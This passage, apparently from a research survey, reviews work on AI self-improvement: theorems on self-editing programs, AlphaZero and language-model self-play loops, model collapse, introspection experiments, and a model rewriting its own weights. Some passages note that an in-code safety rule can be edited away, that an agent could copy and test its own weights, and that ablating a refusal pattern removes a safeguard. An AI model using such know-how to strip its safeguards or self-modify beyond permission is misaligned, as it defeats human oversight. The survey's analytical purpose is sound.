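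In their completeness theorem, Zhang and colleagues argue that some finite series of edits can turn any self-editing program into any other program text, and that every version before the last can still edit itself. The edits can change any part of the program, including the part that does the editing. In the proof, the modifier works through all possible texts in order of length, the evaluator accepts everything, and a last step installs the desired text. The design therefore rules out no program, but this is little evidence that a self-editing program would improve, because nothing in the proof selects better programs over worse ones. The theorem also requires someone to choose a suitable modifier. A program whose modifier always returns the text unchanged fits the definition of a self-editing program but never becomes anything else.

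The paper concludes from this that if a safety rule is part of the program's text, some series of edits removes it. An evaluator that vetoes such edits is also text that the program can edit, so only a barrier that the program cannot write to, such as separate hardware or human control, would be absolute. The existence of such a series does not make a system likely to follow it, but it means that a rule in the code is not guaranteed to stay there.

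The necessity theorem starts instead from a finite system that can write any given text at any place in its own program, leave the rest unchanged, and still have this ability afterwards. It assumes that nothing outside the system supplies it with its own code and that the system itself computes each edit. The theorem concludes that the system must contain a description of its whole body and an interpreter that expands the description. An edit that changes nothing results in the system's complete text, so the system must be able to produce that text. A finite text cannot contain a full copy of itself as a smaller part, so the system has to produce it as a quine does, by expanding a shorter description.

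This conclusion is close to the assumptions. A system that can deliberately rewrite any part of itself obviously needs access to every part, but a system could improve for a long time while leaving most of itself alone. The argument about the empty edit also assumes that the system writes out a complete new program each time, but a program that changes itself in place can overwrite a few memory cells without being able to produce the rest. The rule against outside supply excludes a program that reads its own file from disk, which is an easy way for an agent to get its code. Zhang and colleagues rightly count this as dependence on external support, but the disk only stores the code, and von Neumann's machine also depended on a supply of parts.

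The paper also shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is an improvement. The proof assumes that a program's utility depends only on which outputs it gives for which inputs, and that some programs reach the required level while others do not. The result follows from Rice's theorem, which rules out a general procedure for deciding any property of this kind. Human programmers have no such procedure either, yet they improve software all the time. Zhang and colleagues avoid the problem by judging only what a program does in its first T steps, which a test can always settle. Schmidhuber had similarly argued that Rice's theorem is about infinite classes of functions, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in its life.

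### Whether a neural network needs a full self-description

None of these theorems is about neural networks, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. They present the threshold as a conjecture, and the claim that current language models fall below it as a judgement about the models' architecture, not as a consequence of Kleene's theorem alone. In their view, experiments on what models know about themselves show only fragmentary "quasi-introspection". They add that a model has far too many weights to fit into the text it can read at one time, and that one pass through the network can do only a limited amount of calculation.

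These limits would not prevent the introspection that the formal construction uses. The weights are a file of numbers with finite precision, so an agent with permission could copy them exactly without reading them, as von Neumann's copier does with a tape. It could then run the copy on some test questions and record the results. This would simulate the agent for a limited number of steps, with an ordinary computer doing the calculating. The paper's objection that self-reference over numerical weights can only be approximate is true of a summary that the model forms of its own weights, but not of a copy of the file. However, after running the copy, the agent would know no more about which weights produce which behaviour. Formal introspection is therefore easier to achieve than the self-understanding that would help the agent choose a good edit.

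Evolution is a serious problem for the claim that improvement needs introspection. A cell contains a description that it copies and follows, its DNA, but the organisms that led to humans did not simulate the effects of their DNA or choose changes to it. Random mutation with selection still produced the human brain. Zhang and colleagues place such blind change in von Neumann's degenerative regime, below the threshold. That conflicts with their account of device D, in which random changes to the tape can lead to more sophisticated machines. Von Neumann was describing what blind improvement requires, so his argument lends little support to a threshold for deliberate improvement.

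Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, also improves systems that have no description of themselves. Zhang and colleagues could fairly reply that the network is not improving itself, because a separate program written by people makes the changes. But an AI could write and run such a program to train its successor, without help from people or a description of its own weights.

An AI would need a description of its training program. Von Neumann made a related remark that genes may need to supply only a few cues because they act inside an existing organism. The human genome is far too short to list the connections in an adult brain. A training program is similarly short compared with the network it produces, so an AI could have a complete description of the program it edits and still know very little about the resulting network.

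Zhang and colleagues cite stalled self-improvement loops as evidence for the threshold. Self-Refine, a method in which a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, stops improving them after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, models that revise their reasoning often make it worse. A missing self-description might explain both results, but so might poor evaluation, because in each case the model judges its own output. Zhang and colleagues also discuss model collapse, in which models lose variety as each generation trains on the output of earlier ones, but they regard it as a separate problem that would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself.

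Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the threshold is sharp or gradual. If it is sharp, self-improvement could speed up abruptly when a system crosses it, which would make a fast takeoff more likely. They report no experiment of their own. A direct test would keep the evaluator the same, vary how much of itself a system can inspect, and measure how many rounds pass before the gains stop.

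## Learning from self-play and self-generated training data

A neural network can improve without any description of itself if it produces its own training data. It attempts some problems, an evaluator picks out the better attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like those more likely. The improved network then makes better attempts, which become better training data. This loop has worked very well for board games since 2017. Researchers have since tried it with language models, but most of the gains have levelled off within a few rounds.

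### AlphaZero

The model for this work is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. Its developers at DeepMind, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules of each game and a network with random weights. The network takes a position s and returns

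(p, v) = f(s)

where p is a list of probabilities, one for each move, and v is a prediction of the result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

Before each move, a search program uses the network to look ahead. It explores many continuations, most of them starting with moves that the network rates highly or that have led to good positions so far. The share of continuations that begin with each move gives a new list of probabilities, π. π is usually better than p because it reflects what happens several moves later. Suppose the network gives a queen sacrifice a probability of 2%, but the search finds that it forces checkmate in four moves. Most continuations will then begin with the sacrifice, and π might give it 90%.

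The program chooses moves for both sides this way until the game ends with a result z, which is −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second, a sum over all moves a, is smallest when the network's probabilities match those from the search. The third keeps the weights small. The network learns to guess immediately what the search had to work out. The next search starts from better guesses and gets further with the same amount of computation, so it can improve on the network again. The methods of searching and learning stay the same throughout.

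| Game | Time until AlphaZero overtook an earlier champion | Full training run | Final match of 100 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 4 hours (Stockfish) | 9 hours | 28 wins, 72 draws, no losses against Stockfish |
| Shogi | Under 2 hours (Elmo) | 12 hours | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses against Elmo |
| Go | 8 hours (AlphaGo Lee) | 34 hours | 60 wins, 40 losses against a version of AlphaGo Zero with three days of training |

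DeepMind achieved these times by using 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network. The finished player needed much less hardware. It examined only 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, but made up for this by choosing better positions to examine.

The rules of a game are a perfect evaluator. They determine the winner immediately, without error and with almost no computation, and they are as reliable for superhuman players as for beginners. The network can raise its score only by winning. The rules also determine exactly which position follows each move, so the search never has to test moves in the real world. Because the network plays against itself, its opponent improves at the same rate as it does. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, adopted a new version of the network only if it beat the previous best in 55%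 of their games. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero and kept training one network.

AlphaZero found all twelve of the most popular human chess openings by itself. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) describes how AlphaGo Zero also learned the standard corner sequences that human Go players study, then came to prefer better ones after further training. All this knowledge follows from the rules of the games, but people had taken centuries to work it out.

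This was a very fast takeoff within one game. It could not spread beyond the game, because skill at chess gives a system no knowledge of how to design networks. The improvement also has a limit, which is perfect play.

### Problems that a computer can check

For a language model, the closest equivalent to the rules of chess is a computer that runs programs. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had one language model both set and solve programming problems, and used the programming language Python to check the answers. The model writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to get the output. If the program doubles every number in a list and adds up the results, Python returns 12 for the input [1, 2, 3]. The model may then have to predict the 12, find an input that gives 12 ([6] is also right), or reconstruct the program from several inputs and outputs and a short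 description.

Python rejects programs that crash or that give different outputs on two runs. The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The reward for setting a problem depends on r, the solver's success rate over several attempts. It is 0 if the solver always or never succeeds and 1 − r otherwise, so a problem solved once in ten attempts earns 0.9. Reinforcement learning updates a single set of weights for both roles.

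The first problem was a program that returned its input unchanged. After training, a model with 7 billion weights that specialised in code had raised its average on programming benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%, and on mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%, though it had not trained on any of the mathematics. Larger models gained more, with the overall average rising by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for the one with 7 billion and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. On problems like those in training, the smallest model seemed to level off after about 200 training steps, while the other two continued to improve.

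The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training. The models had already learned to program from human code, and of the two versions with 7 billion weights, the one that had learned from more of it improved more. Some of the gain probably came from the model using its existing abilities better. *Dr. Zero* (2026) connects a similar pair, a question-setter and a solver, to a search engine to bring in outside information.

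*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a model writes the material it learns from, while people supply the questions and answers used to test it. The model is given a passage and writes a "self-edit", such as a list of statements that follow from the passage. An inner loop trains the model on the self-edit, then tests the updated version on questions about the passage without showing it the passage. An outer loop trains the model to write more self-edits like the ones that led to the best results. Accuracy on the questions rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, higher than with material written by GPT-4.1, a stronger model.

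In a second experiment, on visual puzzles, the self-edit specified how to vary the example puzzles and which training settings to use. After the outer loop had run, 72.5% of self-edits led to a correct answer, up from 20%. The test used only eight puzzles, all chosen because the model could solve them with the right settings, and the best settings designed by people still did better.

SEAL comes closer to recursion than Absolute Zero does, because the model gets better at producing its own improvements. But its evaluator is slow, because judging one self-edit requires training a version of the model on it and testing the result. In the puzzle experiment, the program did this 15 times for each training puzzle. New self-edits may also overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones, a problem discussed in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, the software company Arize's conversation with two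 of the researchers.

### Grading by majority vote

Python can't check the answer to most questions. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without an outside check altogether. They start with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. The solver's most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of answers that agree with it, the challenger's reward is

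1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty if the question is worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The challenger then writes 8,000 questions, and the program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree. It trains the solver to give the majority answer, and the next round begins.

A solver can learn from its own votes by training on the answer it gives most often. If it gets a question right six times out of ten, this training will make it right more often, and it may also do better on similar questions. But if four of the ten answers share the same mistake and only three are right, the solver learns the mistake.

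The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks for models of three sizes. The last column gives the share of the largest model's majority answers that Google's Gemini judged correct.

| Round | 0.6 billion weights | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | Correct majority answers (4 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 16.8 | 32.7 | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 27.4 | 39.2 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 27.2 | 39.2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
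| 3 | 25.1 | 37.0 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 25.2 | 38.3 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Every model made most of its gains in the first round. The challenger succeeded in making the questions harder, but this made the vote less reliable. Huang and colleagues doubt that wrong answers fully explain the decline, because models of different sizes began to get worse at very different levels of accuracy. When a single model played both roles, its score peaked after one round.

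*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) reported that R-Zero's gains can reverse if training continues. The model with 4 billion weights started at a score of 46.2, peaked at 49.1 in round three and fell to 34.6 by round ten. One reason was that many questions had no answer, because they left out a condition or contradicted themselves. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in round one to 39.5% in round five.

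The filter favored such questions, though Huang and colleagues had expected it to remove them. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in round five were valid. A question without a right answer tends to get scattered answers, which R-Zero treats as a sign of useful difficulty. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions, the original and one in which they had repaired the 507 invalid questions. The model scored 46.5 with the original and 49.9 with the repaired version.

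The questions also became repetitive. By round five, three types of exercise made up 59.5% of a sample, but their wording varied enough to avoid most of the penalty.

Li and colleagues' own system, R-Quest, trains the solver to reject invalid questions and uses a frozen copy of the original model to spot repeated ones. R-Quest did not collapse, but its score of 51.9 in round ten was only 0.3 points above its best from the first five rounds. The solver also got better at telling valid questions from invalid ones over the rounds, so the loop slightly improved its own evaluator. R-Quest is not a fully closed loop either, because the solver first learned to recognise invalid questions from labels written by GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, and trained on some of those labelled examples again in every round.

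### How variety disappears

R-Zero's repetitive questions resemble model collapse, in which variety can disappear even if the output contains no mistakes. Suppose a model can describe 100 species of bird and writes 100 descriptions, picking a species at random each time. A new model trains only on these descriptions and learns to write about each species as often as it appears in them. Each species has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of being missing, so the new model can describe only about 63 species. Some of these appear three or four times, and those that appear only once are the most likely to vanish next. If the process repeats, on average about 47 species are left after the second generation, 38 after the third and 16 after the tenth. After roughly 200 generations, the model writes about a single species.

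Real models can write far more than 100 texts, which slows the loss considerably. With 10,000 descriptions, the chance of missing any species in the first generation is practically zero. Even so, *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs* (Zenil, 2026) reports that experiments with language models and image generators have found the same pattern, in which the rarest kinds of data disappear first.

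The usual remedy for collapse is fresh data or an outside check. Fresh data helps with variety. If ten of the 100 descriptions in each generation come from the original source, a lost species can return. An outside check mainly helps with accuracy. An ornithologist who corrected every description would keep errors out, but might not notice that nobody had mentioned owls. This fits the results for R-Quest, which did best when it checked for both validity and repetition, collapsed in the later rounds without the validity check, and declined more mildly without the repetition check.

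*RemoteZero* (2026) gives direct evidence on the value of fresh data. Its model learns to answer questions about satellite images without human labels. Over six rounds on a fixed set of questions, accuracy rose from 63.2% after the first round to 71.3% after the sixth, but the last round added only half a point. The developers then repeatedly doubled the number of questions and concluded that the plateau came mainly from the fixed supply of data.

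### Can a model learn about the world from its own output?

In January 2026 Zenil argued that a model trained mainly on its own output will inevitably collapse. It would become more consistent but learn nothing more about the world, so this kind of training couldn't lead to an intelligence explosion.

Zenil's argument has three parts. The first is the loss of variety. The second is that errors accumulate. Let α be the share of fresh data in each round and eₜ the difference between the model's average output and the true average in round t. Then

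eₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)eₜ + ξₜ

where ξₜ is a new random error. If α is 0, nothing pulls the model back towards the truth, and after 100 rounds the typical error is ten times that of a single round. If α is 0.1, it never gets much above 2.3 times. The third part comes from information theory. If a new model Qₜ₊₁ learns about the world P only through the output of the old model Qₜ, then

I(P; Qₜ₊₁) ≤ I(P; Qₜ)

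where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. Similarly, a photocopy of a photocopy can't restore a detail that the first copy lost.

This is a good argument about a model that imitates unselected samples of its own output, but most of the loops above do something else. In Absolute Zero, for example, Python supplies the correct answers, so the new model does not learn only from the old one. Zenil accepts that the argument does not apply to AlphaZero, because the rules of a game are a perfect check, but holds that no such check exists for open-ended subjects such as language or the physical world.

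R-Zero is a fairer test, since its solver learns only from majority votes among its own answers. In the long run it behaved much as Zenil predicts, and by round ten only 2% of its majority answers to valid questions were correct. But for the first three rounds, the largest model's scores rose on benchmarks it had not trained on, which Zenil's argument gives no reason to expect.

This is probably because the inequality measures information, not the computation needed to extract it. The rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. In this sense AlphaZero learned nothing that the rules did not contain, yet it went from random play to beating Stockfish. A language model may also know every fact it needs for a proof and still be unable to find the proof. Training in a closed loop can improve that kind of skill, but it can't discover whether a new drug works.

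AI research lies somewhere between chess and medicine in how much it depends on information from the outside world. Training a network is a calculation, so a system with enough computing power would need no new facts about the world to find out how well a new design learns from existing data.

The argument about accumulating errors also depends on each round adding an error of about the same size. A model that doubled the amount of data it generated each round could shrink the random part of the error fast enough that the total stayed bounded. This would soon take a great deal of compute, and it would not remove errors that come from the training method.

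As a remedy, Zenil proposes combining neural networks with programs that search for short rules that could have produced the data. Zenil writes that self-improvement depends on "a test whose outcome is not fixed by the model's own current beliefs". The requirement is sensible, but a language model can already meet it by writing and running a program.

### What an open-ended loop would need

The most important condition is an evaluator that stays reliable as the problems get harder. Python and programs that check mathematical proofs meet this condition because they can check an answer without being able to find it. A majority vote doesn't, since it is only as reliable as the solver. Programming and mathematics are therefore the best candidates for a long-running loop. Even there, a system could exploit gaps in a test suite, whereas the rules of chess have no such gaps.

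The loop also needs a supply of new kinds of problems. Python can check an endless variety of programs, but most are pointless, and harder puzzles are not always more useful. Too much novelty can also hurt. When Li and colleagues made R-Quest stricter about repetition, its questions became more varied but its scores fell, perhaps because it rejected harder versions of familiar exercises. If the subject is the outside world, some of the new problems have to come from new observations.

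Finally, the network needs enough capacity for what it learns. In both Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the smallest model stopped improving first. People or the system itself would have to train a larger network from time to time.

A loop that met all these conditions could keep making the system better at mathematics or programming without becoming recursive, because the training program would stay the same. The loop would become recursive only if the system used its programming skill to improve that program, and testing each change would then take a training run. In their September 2026 survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wu, Xu and colleagues find that some systems have become better at producing their own updates in limited settings, but that no study has yet demonstrated self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

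## Experiments on what language models know about themselves

A model that learns from its own attempts at problems needs to know little about itself beyond which problems it gets wrong. If it also knew why, it could choose its changes more carefully and might improve in fewer rounds. It could find out why by introspection, or by studying itself from outside with the tools human researchers use on neural networks.

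Asking a model about itself does not show how it reached its answer. For example, developers can set a model's temperature, a number that controls how randomly it picks each word, and some models seem able to report theirs. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model told to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, whatever the real setting. It apparently judged by the style of its text, and a different model could judge just as well by reading the same text. Researchers say a model has privileged access when it has information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

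### Concept injection

In 2025 Anthropic published an experiment that avoids this problem by changing a model's internal states directly. When a network processes text, each layer passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Activations change with every piece of text, while the weights stay the same. Lindsey (2026) describes the method in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. To find the pattern for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The experiment then adds this pattern, v, to the activations h at one layer while the model is answering a question about something else:

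h′ = h + αv

where α is the strength of the injection. The prompt explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model, and asked if it noticed one and what it was about. An answer counted as a success only if it made sense, reported an injection, named the right concept, and reported the injection before mentioning the concept. Without the last condition, a model could notice that it was writing about bread and work out the rest from its own text.

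Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time on 50 randomly chosen words at the best injection strength and the best layer, about two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released Claude models reported one. The injections also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain its reports.

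Most trials failed. The model usually missed weak injections, and when an injection was strong, the injected concept dominated its answer. After an injection of "ocean", the model once denied noticing anything and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When researchers asked only if the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just two of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

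Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine released models, but among the others, more capable models were not consistently better. Fine-tuning had a large effect. Before any fine-tuning, models gave so many false alarms that their reports were worthless, and so did some versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained not to refuse requests.

In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer where it made no sense. When asked about it, the model called the word an accident. But when Lindsey also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from just before that word, the model accepted the word as intentional. The model was therefore using its earlier internal states to judge whether it had meant to write something, and a researcher could mislead it by altering them.

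### Replications and criticisms in 2026

The basic effect also occurs in models from other companies. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large open models. When incoherent answers are excluded, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of trials and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in up to 31.7%, depending on the layer. Neither model reported an injection in a few dozen trials without one. But they named the right concept in at most 13.9% and 12.9% of trials, respectively.

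The models' wrong guesses had little to do with the concepts Lederman and Mahowald had injected. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". The model was also much less likely to mention the right concept when the injection stopped before it began its answer. This suggests that the model detects only that something is unusual, and that it often names the right concept because the injection pushes it towards saying that word. Some of the reports of detection are doubtful too. At one of the better settings, injections also made Qwen claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, though it reported injected thoughts more often.

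*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces how Google's Gemma 3, with 27 billion weights, detects injections. Some of its internal features respond to the injection and suppress other features that would produce the answer "no". The ability comes from the part of fine-tuning that contrasts better answers with worse ones. Fine-tuning also seems to hide some of the ability. When the researchers removed the pattern of activations that makes the model refuse requests, detection at one strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. In another test, they trained a single list of numbers to add to the activations, which raised detection by 75 percentage points for concepts not used in training, without more false alarms.

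Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models are detecting changes to their activations. In Lindsey's experiment, every injection also makes the trial unusual, so a model that noticed only that something was unusual would get the same score. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, reported injections in these trials too. When the prompt offered "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish manipulated text from an injection. Singh and colleagues add that a one-line rule could report an injection whenever the activations were unusually large, and that this would not count as introspection.

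Outsiders cannot run this test on the Claude models that Lindsey used. Lindsey also has some contrary evidence, since the models could copy out a sentence correctly and still name a concept injected while they were reading it. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could be aware of a state without knowing where it came from. For self-improvement, though, it matters more that the reports seldom identify what is unusual. It would be useful if a model could reliably tell that something was wrong, but it would still have to find the fault.

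### Predicting one's own behaviour

A model could also show self-knowledge by predicting what it will do. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced a test of this in *Looking Inward*. They trained one model to predict its own behaviour from records of that behaviour, and trained a second model to predict the first from the same records. If the first model predicts itself in new cases better than the second does, it must be using something that is not in the records. They found this advantage for short answers, but not for longer ones. A model could gain the advantage by starting to work out its answer and reporting a detail of it. A person who is asked what they would say can do the same without knowing how their brain produces the answer.

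The second model might also do worse because it is a different kind of network. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore controls for how similar two models are, and similarity explained most of the apparent advantage. The same issue arises in Li, Guo and colleagues' *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), where models learned to describe what individual features inside a version of Llama 3.1 respond to. A copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100, compared with 70.3 for a Qwen model of the same size. But the slightly older Llama 3 scored 77.0, so a closely related model could describe the features as well as a copy could.

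Other results are mixed. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that models' explanations of their own answers helped predict their behaviour better than explanations from unrelated models did, even when those models were stronger. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), two small models learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect an answer, but neither predicted its own answers better than the other model did. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks in favourable conditions, but is not reliable.

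These tests all concern particular answers or features. To choose what to improve, a system would more often need to know its general tendencies, such as when it gives in to pressure. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this kind of knowledge in 12 models, including versions of Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5. For each school or university subject, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected. They then compared several ways of predicting these rates, using the correlation between the predictions and the measured behaviour. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose and fell together exactly, and a correlation of 0 would mean that the predictions were useless.

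| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| Another model's prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model's answer about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
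| Other models' answers about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

The models could describe roughly how AI assistants behave, but could say almost nothing accurate about how they themselves differed from other assistants. Even in tests of whether agents follow a set policy, where almost all the reliable variation was specific to the individual model, the models' descriptions of themselves were almost useless. These descriptions were also too favorable. For example, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give in to an objection, whatever the subject. The newest models were not detectably better than small ones at describing their own tendencies, although the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

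Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour in the records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before training. A system that repeatedly changed its weights would have the same problem and would need to measure itself again after each round.

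### Habits that a model learned in training

Models do better at describing a strong habit they recently learned. Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, used three tests that Betley and colleagues had devised. In one, the model learns to always choose a gamble over a safe payment, from examples that never mention risk or describe the model's character. The researchers then ask it, "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" In another, the model learns to write insecure code, and in the third it learns to steer a conversation so that the other person says a particular word.

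Bozoukov and colleagues found that a very small change to the weights was enough. The weights of one part of a layer form a table, W, with d rows and k columns, and the researchers changed it by

ΔW = BA

where B is a single column of d numbers and A a single row of k numbers. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000, this means learning 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million. After training, the models described their habit correctly in 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code. For the two secret words they tried, the figures were 66% and 56%.

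The researchers could get nearly the same answers by adding one fixed pattern to the original model's activations. This suggests that training simply pushes the model towards risk in everything it writes, including its descriptions of itself. If so, the model can describe the habit correctly without having examined itself. The pattern for risk also had little effect on answers about code, so the training had not given the model a general ability to describe its habits.

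*Self-Interpretability* (2025) used a harder test, in which the model could not have guessed the answer from general knowledge about AI. The researchers trained GPT-4o to make choices using random numerical preferences, such as how much natural light in a flat should count compared with quiet surroundings. The model could then report these preferences accurately. Further training made its reports more accurate, including for choices it had not been trained to make. However, the model may have learned a description of the preferences along with the preferences themselves.

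Such reports can also follow later changes in a model. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, which can make a model behave harmfully in unrelated conversations. These versions rated themselves as more harmful than the original model rated itself, and their ratings fell after training that reversed the effect. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes a more systematic way to get such reports. The researchers gave many copies of a model different known habits, then trained one small set of additional weights to make any of the copies state its habit. They tested these weights on copies with habits that were not used in training.

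### What researchers can read from a network

Interpretability is the study of how networks work inside. A single activation is usually hard to interpret because it helps represent many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each list of activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. One such set for Llama 3.1 8B has about 131,000 features for each layer. Researchers might label a feature "city names" if it is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris".

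Researchers can find out what a set of activations does by replacing it and seeing if the output changes. Li, Guo and colleagues give the example of a model completing the sentence "Paris is the capital of". The researcher copies some activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of" into this run. If the answer changes from France to Italy, those activations carry the information about which city the prompt names. With many such experiments, researchers can trace a chain of causes through the network, like the one that lets Gemma 3 report injections.

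There is no accepted figure for how much of a whole model's behaviour these methods explain, but narrower measurements show large gaps. Researchers can test a feature's label by having another model use it to predict where in a text the feature will be active. For the Llama features, predictions from the standard labels had an average correlation of 0.43 with the features' actual activity, which corresponds to roughly 19% of the variation. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, 4,500 features accounted for 62% of the variation in how often Gemma 3 noticed different concepts. That is much better, but it covers only one unusual behaviour of one model, and nobody has a comparable account of how a large model writes a program.

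### AI agents as interpretability researchers

AI agents can do much of this research, because it consists of writing prompts, running a network and comparing numbers. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that studies the features of Google's Gemma 2 models. One agent proposes several explanations for a feature, writes prompts that should tell them apart, and revises the explanations after seeing the results. For a feature that is active on French text, the agent might propose that it responds to accents, test it on accented Spanish words, and reject that explanation if the feature stays inactive. Another agent looks for interesting features by comparing the activations that different groups of prompts produce.

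The explanations were better than labels a model wrote in one attempt, and the system found features related to particular languages and to safety. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tests how well agents do similar research on chains of causes inside a network, and *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) does the same for research on sparse autoencoders.

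An agent with access to its own weights could apply the same methods to a copy of itself, without using introspection. Its explanations would have the same gaps. An AI could work through many more features than a person could, but filling those gaps may require better tools as well as more labour.

### Knowing what to change

A model that accurately reports a state may still be far from able to correct it. If a model takes too many risks and reports this correctly, it would still have to know which weights produce the habit, and what else they do, to correct it by editing its weights. In the experiment on risk, the researchers knew where to look because they had put the habit there. A habit from ordinary training may involve weights throughout the network, and an edit may damage something else. For example, removing Gemma 3's pattern for refusal improved its reports of injections, but also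 removed a safeguard against harmful requests and made the model lose coherence more easily under strong injections.

The experiments by Li, Guo and colleagues come closest to self-understanding in the sense that matters here, the ability to predict what a change would do. They trained a small Qwen model to predict how replacing some of its activations would affect its answer to questions like the one about Paris. Its predictions were exactly right in 64.0% of cases, up from 5.0% before this training. A Llama model trained to predict the same changes to Qwen was right in 54.1%, so Qwen's advantage in predicting itself was real but fairly small. These were temporary changes to the activations for one simple type of sentence, and it is much harder to predict how a permanent change to the weights will affect everything a model does.

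None of this is the complete self-description that Zhang and colleagues require for lasting self-improvement. But a system may not need one if it can test changes on a copy of itself and keep those that help. For example, ordinary training produced the list of numbers that raised Gemma 3's detection of injections by 75 points, without anyone needing to know in advance which numbers would work.

Blandfort and Pawar's results partly support this reply. Measurements of a model's behaviour provided the most useful information about it, and another model could use them at least as well as the model itself. An AI could therefore learn a good deal about itself from its own test results and those of similar models.

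Insight would still save time. Suppose one in 100 possible changes to a training program helps, and each takes a day to test. A system that chooses at random will need about 100 days for each improvement. If it understands enough to discard most of the bad ideas, and one in ten of the changes it tests works, it will need about ten days. Whether self-knowledge makes this much difference depends on the kind of change, and a system might get the same benefit from general knowledge of how networks learn.

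Experiments can also mislead if they do not closely resemble the real task. Blandfort and Pawar had an AI write new scenarios like those in their tests, and measured how the models behaved in them. Behaviour in the new scenarios had an average correlation of only 0.14 with behaviour in the original tests, lower than for some predictions that models made without being observed. An AI that tested a changed copy of itself on invented tasks could easily keep a change that made it worse at its actual work.

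## A 27B language model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026), Fan, He and colleagues let a language model write new values into its own weights and run this kind of test on the changed copies. The model was Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8% without any training. Almost all of this gain came from answers that now finished before they reached a length limit. Every attempt started from the original weights, so the study does not show that one improvement makes the next one better.

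### What happens in a session

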